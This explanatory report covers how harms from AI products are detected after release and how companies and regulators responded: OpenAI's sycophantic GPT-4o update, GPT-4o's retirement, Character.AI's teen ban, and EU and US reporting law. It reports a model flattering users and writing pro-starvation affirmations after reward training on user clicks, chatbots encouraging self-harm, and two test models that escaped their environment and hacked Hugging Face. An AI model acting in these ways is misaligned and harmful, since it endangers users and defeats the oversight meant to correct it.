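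The choice of website may matter as much as the software. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* (2021) reviewed 14 studies, most of which found signals between three months and nine years before regulators acted. Most of the successes came from specialised health forums, which have more patient experiences and fewer irrelevant posts than Twitter. But these studies looked for harms that regulators had since confirmed, so they can show how many of those harms a monitor would have caught, but not how many false alarms it would have raised.

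### Have language models changed the result?

Language models are much better at reading informal posts than the software WEB-RADR used. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) covers 83 studies of language models in drug safety, published between January 2022 and March 2026. In Xue and colleagues' system, 88% of the side effects the model extracted from Reddit posts were correct, and it found 78% of those present. However, an earlier filter had missed about 31% of the relevant posts. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the system captured only a little over half of the side effects in the posts it screened.

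Better reading of public posts can reveal effects nobody was looking for. In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 410,198 Reddit posts. Of the 67,008 people who said they were taking one of the drugs, 29,172 described a side effect. Nearly 4% of those mentioned reproductive symptoms, mainly menstrual changes, and others described chills or hot flushes. The researchers had not found these effects in earlier reports on the drugs, and they treat them as hypotheses to test because weight loss can itself disrupt periods.

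The number of posts about the ten most common side effects rose month by month, but so did the total number of posts about the drugs, and the researchers found no distinct shift in any symptom.

The evidence for earlier warning is weaker. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that many side effects of the antidepressant sertraline appeared on Reddit or WebMD hundreds of days before the first matching FDA report. But their FDA data begin in 2005, and sertraline had been on sale in the United States since the early 1990s, so the FDA may have received reports of the same effects years earlier. A first mention is also much weaker evidence than an alert, because among hundreds of thousands of posts, the earliest apparent mention may be a mistake by the model or a symptom with another cause. Yu and colleagues warn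 that the earlier dates don't prove earlier detection of a risk.

These three studies show that WEB-RADR's result no longer reflects how well software can read posts. But none of them repeats its test, which included pairs with no known link as well as real harms. It is therefore still unclear whether a broad search of social media would now find harms earlier than established reports do, and how many false alarms it would produce.

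### Where the comparison with AI products fails

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for years, so regulators can combine old and new reports about it. An AI product can change several times in a few weeks under the same name, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. Reports from February and April may therefore be about effectively different products. Combining them could hide a new fault, but separating them leaves few reports for each version.

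The two-by-two table also needs a large pool of reports about many products, all using the same terms. Drug regulators use a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, to count "threw up" and "vomiting" as the same event. AI has no agreed equivalent for harms such as emotional dependence, and the AI Incident Database has only about 1,600 reports. Analysts could fill the table with forum posts instead, comparing the share of posts about one chatbot that mention dependence with the share for all the others. But a companion app attracts different people from a coding tool, so a high ratio between the two shares might be due more to the users than to the product.

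AI companies have a large advantage over drug manufacturers, who often learn of a side effect only when somebody reports it. An AI company can search its own records for a suspected problem and compare people who received an update with people who did not, sometimes within days. Regulators and researchers can do this only if the company gives them the data or runs the comparison for them.

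## How have AI companies acted on user feedback?

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so the company released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### The update that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company does several checks before releasing an update. It runs the model on fixed sets of questions, asks experienced staff to chat with it, and tests for dangerous answers. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an *A/B test* and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use.

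None of these checks specifically measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Some experienced testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good test scores and apparently happy users, and chose to launch.

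Users soon complained about the flattery, and some tested how far it went. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI later wrote that the model had fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could have affected many people.

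The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its checks, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one, which it had expected to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

The new rule gives more weight to testers' impressions, and how many good updates it holds back depends on how often those impressions are wrong. Because testers spend their days looking for faults, they may feel that something is slightly off in many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers' doubts in April were unusual.

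OpenAI also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". The replay of posts on r/ChatGPT suggests that a monitor could have flagged this use four to six months earlier.

### What happens when a model trains on thumbs-up clicks

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

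Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles. One possible reply points out the risks, and another praises the user's courage. These invented scores out of 10 show how the weight of the clicks decides which reply the model learns to give:

| Reply | Main signal | Clicks | Total if clicks count for 20% | Total if clicks count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
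| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once clicks count for more than a third of the total. Training then pushes the model towards praise. The score from clicks rises from 5 to 9, while the score on the main signal falls from 8 to 6. Someone who saw only the clicks would think the model had improved greatly.

Clicks can be a fair guide to quality as long as companies don't train models on them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also reward flattery, which does little damage if the amount of flattery stays about the same between versions, but training on clicks changes that amount. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of the same process, in which a model exploits the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that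 a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the training did. If users reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the test, so including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Users also click before they know how a chatbot's advice will turn out. Someone whom ChatGPT has encouraged to quit a job may click thumbs-up that day and regret the decision months later. In its first account, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with bad advice whose results users eventually see, but less with dependence, because a person who relies on a chatbot for company may stay satisfied for years.

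The clicks probably contributed to the flattery, but this is not certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes that had looked good separately may have caused the problem together. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without each change in turn, and it reports no such experiment in either of its accounts.

### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

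In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The older models disappeared from each account when it received GPT-5, with no notice period, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI.

OpenAI knew how many people used ChatGPT and what they asked about, but that data couldn't show how much people would mind losing a particular model. Altman seemed a little surprised by the backlash, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. The reaction extended beyond English speakers, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing GPT-4o, which they saw as a friend.

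Other complaints were more practical. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Some of the anger also arose because the program that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question broke on the first day. Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A count of angry posts from that day would have combined complaints about this temporary fault with complaints about the loss of GPT-4o.

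OpenAI reacted quickly. On 8 August, the day after GPT-5's launch, Altman said that Plus subscribers would be able to keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August the model was available again to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Fortune (2025) reported that he admitted to journalists that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". The company also planned to make GPT-5 warmer, according to VentureBeat. But free users did not get GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* (2025) objected that this abandoned vulnerable people who could not pay $20 a month.

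According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. Paying users who chose the restored GPT-4o might therefore lose it in the conversations where they wanted it most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their help with creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating. This time it kept to its decision, except that business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. It also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI.

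### How many people still used it?

Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, though he set no threshold. The 0.1% figure was therefore central to the decision, but it is easy to underestimate how many people it represents. If half of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users used it on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people.

Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, yet OpenAI appears to have divided by all users. If one user in 20 pays, the share among people who had the choice would be 20 times as high:

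0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only on some days. OpenAI probably lowered the figure too by making a newer model the default and letting ChatGPT switch emotional conversations away from GPT-4o. Even so, the great majority of paying users had probably switched to other models by January.

### Did OpenAI discover a harm or give in to a minority?

One interpretation of the August reversal is that users told OpenAI about a harm that its usage figures had not shown. People had built their work and routines around GPT-4o and lost it overnight. Altman accepted this when he called the sudden removal of models that people relied on for their work "a mistake". Wu argues that a newer version may not effectively replace the old one for long-time users, even if it is technically better.

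Critics of the reversal can argue that OpenAI yielded to a vocal minority. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analysed 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. The campaign did last, as Wu found 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. But a determined group can produce that many posts in eight months without representing many of ChatGPT's users.

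More seriously, the critics saw the attachment itself as a reason for concern. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. If so, the protesters, like the users who clicked thumbs-up, were approving of the quality that might be harming them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) points out that users wanted ChatGPT's warmth back that August, while the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claimed in a lawsuit that this warmth had encouraged their son to kill himself.

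Both interpretations can be partly right, because whether to remove a model suddenly is a separate decision from whether to keep it indefinitely. Distress at a sudden loss is good evidence that people need notice, but poor evidence that the model was good for them, since people may also be distressed to lose something that harms them.

How OpenAI removed the model may have mattered as much as the loss itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* found that posts describing the change as forced were more likely to include demands for rights and a say in OpenAI's decisions. The study used separate word lists to detect these descriptions and demands, but both lists concern choice and control, so the method may explain part of the link.

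Notice did not prevent grief, however. GPT-4o's final removal in February 2026 followed a six-month reprieve and two weeks' warning, but it still coincided with one of the two largest bursts of Reddit posts about lost AI companions. The reprieve gave people time to adapt, but it may also have deepened some attachments. OpenAI could have used those months to study whether the remaining users were better or worse off with GPT-4o, but its retirement announcement includes only the number of these users and their preferences.

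### Character.AI shuts out teenagers

Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional and real characters, didn't know how many of its users were children, because it relied largely on the ages people declared. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) estimated that a ban on under-18s would affect about 2 million of the app's 20 million users. A year later, state attorneys general counted 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 in the United States alone, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because many of those accounts may have been inactive. But neither includes children who claimed to be adults. One user quoted in Futurism's *Big Changes* believed that most users were under 18.

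Character.AI also missed dangerous characters on its own site. In 2024 the BBC found chatbots impersonating two dead British teenagers. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes both cases. The company could have found these chatbots by searching the site for the names, as an outsider could.

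Parents took the most serious complaints to court. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after becoming attached to Character.AI's chatbots, sued the company. The same day, the company introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Two Texas families later alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and violence against a child's parents. The company made more safety changes after lawsuits and press reports, according to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*.

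On 29 October 2025, a year after the Setzer lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It also introduced software that estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose to chat with, according to The Verge's report, copied in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

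Many users who said they were minors were sad or angry. Some blamed the developers or worried parents, and one blamed other teenagers for not using the chatbots "normally". The company's chief executive said the ban would stand regardless of the backlash, according to Mashable's report, copied in Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025). Unlike OpenAI in August, Character.AI had decided beforehand that its users' wishes would not determine the outcome. The company said it was concerned that open-ended chat might affect teenagers badly "even when content controls work perfectly".

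### Monitoring, lawsuits or the press?

Character.AI said it acted after evaluating news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, but did not mention its own usage records. The sequence of events also suggests that outside pressure was the main cause. The ban came one day after two senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors, and followed several lawsuits, an official inquiry into seven chatbot companies and a year of damaging press reports.

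Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, doubted that the company had acted just to be a good corporate citizen, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025). Internal monitoring may still have played some part, because a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to publish what it knew. The public evidence can't separate the effects of the lawsuits and the press, since journalists covered the lawsuits and their reports prompted more questions from officials.

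Meta changed its chatbots after similar pressure. In 2025, Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that Meta's rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples in the documents inaccurate and said it had removed them. It later announced plans to let parents in four countries block chatbot characters and see summaries of what their children discussed with AI, starting in early 2026.

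It is hard to tell how well Character.AI's ban worked. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a *Complaint* (2026) that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birth date, and that a feature offered in place of those chats contained romantic and violent stories. These are claims in a lawsuit, not findings. But the company's current chief executive said in a sworn statement that removing minors' access took several months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

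The ban itself could also have caused distress. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban but said the company had not addressed what would happen to young people who had become dependent on the chatbots and suddenly lost them. She added that adults could become dependent too.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). By then it had about 12 million monthly users. If the earlier figure of 20 million used the same definition, the app had lost about 8 million users, and only about 2 million of them could have been declared minors. The rest may have been adults, or children who had never given their real age.

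The ban was only one cause of the company's failure, and may not have been the main one. Advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, mostly after the ban was announced, and subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that month. But the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, partly because of computing costs, and lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny discouraged investors.

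### Measuring flattery without asking the user

A company can look for sycophancy without relying on users' approval. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes results Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

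The breakdown by subject helps a safety team decide what to test. Test questions mostly about careers and money could easily miss the problem. A classifier like this might also have caught OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, because it gives flattering replies bad scores even if users love them.

The classifier would lose some of this advantage if Anthropic used its judgments as a reward in training. Claude might then learn to score well on the classifier, for example by raising a minor objection before agreeing with everything the user said. To check whether Claude had really become more honest, Anthropic would need to keep a second measure out of training, such as human readers' judgments of a random sample.

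### Speed, reversibility and evidence

The table compares the three cases with Anthropic's reversal of the lower reasoning setting in Claude Code in spring 2026.

| Case | Time to respond | What the company could undo | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 3 days to new instructions, 5 to full rollback | The whole update | User feedback and internal signals |
| Removal of GPT-4o | 1 day to promise its return, 5 to restore it for all paying users | The removal | Public protest |
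| Lower reasoning setting in Claude Code | 34 days | The setting | User complaints |
| Minors on Character.AI | Same day for first measures after the Setzer lawsuit, 12 months to announce the ban | Future access, but not past harm | Lawsuits, press reports, and questions from regulators |

How quickly the companies acted had little to do with how serious the harm was. Character.AI faced the most serious allegations and took the longest to make its largest change. OpenAI and Anthropic were reversing recent decisions and still had the earlier model or setting, so a mistaken reversal would have done them little harm. Character.AI had no safer version to restore, because the danger came from open-ended chat, which was the main thing people used the app for.

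Companies did not always respond faster to stronger evidence either. After one day of protest, OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o, before anyone could have studied how many people needed it or why. Anthropic took nearly five weeks to restore Claude Code's setting, partly because it could not reproduce the reported problems. OpenAI's quick decision was reasonable because it could remove the model again later, which it did.

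A company can also lose the ability to reverse or study a decision. OpenAI offers developers fixed versions of some older models, but Wu reports that the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI ended developers' access to the later version that ChatGPT had used. Outside researchers can therefore no longer run that version to test whether it encouraged dependence.

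## How have regulators and lawmakers used these signals?

Regulators rely on what companies must report by law and on what they learn from the press, the courts and the public. Few of them can see a company's usage records, and they cannot roll back a product update.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect evidence on how their products perform after they go on sale (*post-market monitoring*, Article 72). Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights (Article 73). Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, have a similar duty to report incidents (Article 55).

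The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date of the rules for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A system already on sale by then is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it.

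Guides to the law disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The later dates are the relevant ones because the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply until then.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider will have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. Otherwise, investigators could find that the version they need to test no longer exists.

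The deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report, so Article 73 depends on good monitoring under Article 72. But the EU has dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Companies can adapt their monitoring to their products, but regulators may struggle to compare companies that choose different indicators.

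Makers of general-purpose AI models have had to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for those models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

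The Code comes closer than any other European text to requiring companies to read public posts. Signatories agree to review press reports, social media posts and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also consider monitoring public forums for patterns of use, one of several methods listed, but they needn't adopt it. A company could meet the first commitment by searching for its product's name next to words such as "hospital". Because that search looks only for incidents, it would have missed the growth in discussion of therapy on r/ChatGPT.

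Signatories to the Code must report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days of suspecting, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused it. They may combine similar incidents in one report, and must describe any related patterns they have found through monitoring. These rules suit a single crisis better than a slow trend. For example, the Code doesn't specify how large a rise in users with possible signs of psychosis must be before signatories have to report it.

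### What American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of *frontier models*, the largest and most capable AI models. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

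The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The company then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state sued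 OpenAI in November, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The EU's Code appears to have broader disclosure rules than SB 53, because it covers a model's whole life. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports California receives. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and even legislators may see copies redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps details of weaknesses from attackers. But Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety.

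New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It too will let both developers and the public report incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will run the scheme and can write further rules. New York could therefore ask for more data without passing another law.

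California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thoughts and to take steps such as referring users to outside help, according to CalMatters (2025). From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service.

That number will be hard to interpret because the law does not ask for the number of users. Suppose a company makes 100,000 referrals one year and 200,000 the next. If its users increased from 10 million to 20 million, the rate has not changed:

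100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 200,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1%

The increase could also come from better detection. A company whose software misses most suicidal users will report few referrals and may look safer than a competitor that finds them and offers help.

| Duty | Data stream | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents; under the voluntary Code, also press reports and public posts | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
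| EU, Article 72 | Data on how high-risk systems perform | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | From January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chats, and yearly counts of crisis referrals | Since January 2026; counts from July 2027 |

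The monitoring required by these laws covers a company's product rather than the public at large, so it is unlikely to capture how non-users feel about AI or a trend that spans several products.

### How incident databases collect their cases

Public incident databases provide a view across companies. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event, and lists both incidents, in which harm occurred, and *hazards*, which could have led to harm. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from the news, and editors check them. The two databases cover much the same subject, but Rowe and colleagues count over 17,000 entries in the OECD's monitor and over 1,600 in the AI Incident Database. Because the totals differ about tenfold, neither can serve as an estimate of how much harm AI does.

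Counts drawn from news depend on journalists as well as on events:

recorded incidents = harmful events × chance of press coverage × chance that the database includes the story

Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen each month and the press covers 2% of them. A database that includes every reported event will record 20 incidents a month. If a scandal then leads editors to assign more reporters to the subject and coverage rises to 6%, the database will record 60, even though the number of harmful events hasn't changed. The count can also fall while harm grows, because the tenth case of the same kind is less newsworthy than the first.

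The new legal duties could help to measure this gap. The Commission wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD's monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If both used the same definitions, an analyst could compare the incidents that companies report with those in the news. Suppose companies report 100 incidents, the news database has 80, and 20 appear in both. Companies have then reported a quarter of the incidents in the news. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 400:

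100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But a news story may prompt a company to file a report, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Regulators would still learn that many incidents reach neither list.

### How companion chatbots became a political issue

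Companion chatbots are the clearest case of public signals leading to official action. The table shows the main steps after Sewell Setzer's family sued Character.AI in October 2024.

| Date | Official action | Main evidence or concern |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | Reuters' report on Meta's internal rules for chatbots |
| September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI | Deaths linked to ChatGPT |
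| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to provide information | Concern that children may trust and become attached to chatbots |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | Deaths of teenagers, and their parents' testimony |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general write to AI companies about flattering and delusional answers | Press reports of deaths and other harm |
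| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Alleged gaps in the app's protection of children |
| Autumn 2026 | Attorneys general contest the sale of Character.AI's chats | 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 |

None of this evidence appears to have come from continuous monitoring. The figure of 2.1 million accounts comes closest, because it can only have come from the company's records, but it is a single count that became public after Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy.

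The FTC's inquiry was partly meant to fill this gap. The commission can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. It asked the seven companies how they measure, test and monitor harm to children before and after releasing a product. It wanted to find out whether the companies monitored this harm, and was not acting on monitoring results.

The commission did have one regular source of data, consumer complaints. WIRED reported in October 2025 that about 200 complaints had mentioned ChatGPT since its launch. Most concerned ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful alleged serious psychological harm. These all arrived between March and August 2025, when the press was also starting to cover such cases. With so few complaints about a product with hundreds of millions of users, the commission could have found cases worth investigating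 but could not have measured a trend.

California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025. The stricter one, AB 1064, would have restricted children's access to them. Newsday reported that the bill covered systems that simulate a "humanlike relationship" by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, with penalties of $25,000 per violation. According to ArcaMax, its supporters included the parents of Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user who had killed himself. The technology industry objected that the bill would also take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

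Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed the narrower SB 243. In his veto message (California Legislature), he objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI and said SB 243's reports would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots affect mental health. He chose to gather more information before restricting access, although the first referral counts were nearly two years away. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that technology groups had lobbied aggressively on the bills and that Newsom largely sided with them.

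The attorneys general who wrote in December asked for something closer to continuous monitoring. They wanted companies to handle psychological harm somewhat as they handle security breaches, with timelines for detecting and responding to it and notices to affected users. Their letter was not binding, but it asked for more than the yearly count SB 243 requires.

### Do regulators act too late?

The dates support the complaint that officials are slow. Setzer's family sued in October 2024, and California's first referral counts are due 33 months later. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in the first nine of those months. In Europe, the amendment delayed duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months. Rowe and colleagues argue that measures tend to react to harm instead of preventing it because research on AI harm lags behind new products.

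Earlier warnings would not necessarily have led officials to act sooner. The Setzer lawsuit was filed in the same month that PuLSE, the system for monitoring r/ChatGPT, would have sent its first alert about therapy, so officials had a serious public signal about chatbots and emotional dependence at least as early as monitoring could have provided one. Most of the delay came afterwards, while they decided whether the problem was widespread and what to do about it. Regular figures on how many people were affected might have shortened that delay.

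### Or do vivid cases lead to bad rules?

Critics also say that officials respond too readily to whatever is in the news. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this argument in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. When someone expresses alarm, everyone who hears about it can think of the danger more easily, and some of them express alarm too. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an *availability cascade*.

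A cascade of public concern grows because people who know little about a risk take other people's concern as evidence, while those who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Activists, journalists and politicians can deliberately set one off by publicising a striking case. One case that Kuran and Sunstein revisit is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. Fear about it helped to produce an expensive federal clean-up law in 1980, although in their view the evidence of harm to residents' health was weak.

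Monitoring can contribute to a cascade of this kind. A death leads to news coverage, which leads people to post about similar experiences, complain to regulators and submit cases to incident databases. Journalists can then report that posts, complaints and incidents are all rising, and an official may mistake these increases for independent confirmation of one another.

Vivid cases can also lead lawmakers to write rules for the wrong people. The best-known cases involve teenagers, and SB 243's break reminders are for children, but some adults also lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. Lawmakers using figures for all age groups might have given more weight to how long people use a chatbot, or to signs of delusion.

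However, a cascade can start from a real danger, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes draw attention to neglected risks. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI published an estimate that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. This suggests that the lawmakers' concern applied to far more people than the few in the news.

Political events also only partly fit the theory. If alarm alone had determined the outcome, AB 1064 would probably have become law, since a bereaved family and a prominent children's charity supported it. But the industry lobbied against it. Companies also held most of the data that could have shown whether the fears were exaggerated, so waiting for better evidence would hardly have helped unless officials first demanded it.

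Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to slow cascades with expert review, comparisons of costs and benefits, and a public source of reliable information on risks. Regular usage figures would be such a source for AI, and would address both criticisms of regulators. They could show that a problem was growing before anyone died, or that a shocking case was extremely rare. The figures would have to include both the number of people affected and the total number of users, which no American or European law in the table clearly requires.

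### When governments pay for monitoring

Public bodies have begun to support or carry out monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute supported Dai and colleagues' study of r/ChatGPT and helped fund the search for misbehaving AI agents on X. The OECD runs its incident monitor, and the US Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI. Rowe and colleagues searched Reddit for $3,500, so cost is not a serious obstacle to searching public posts.

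Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start cheaply, by having officials who already catalogue AI risks look for evidence of harm in public channels. Governments could later add an ombudsman who takes reports of harm from citizens. Asking companies to volunteer data is simpler than compelling them, but companies with the most to hide may withhold it, so a regulator that relied on voluntary figures could end up watching the most cooperative companies most closely.

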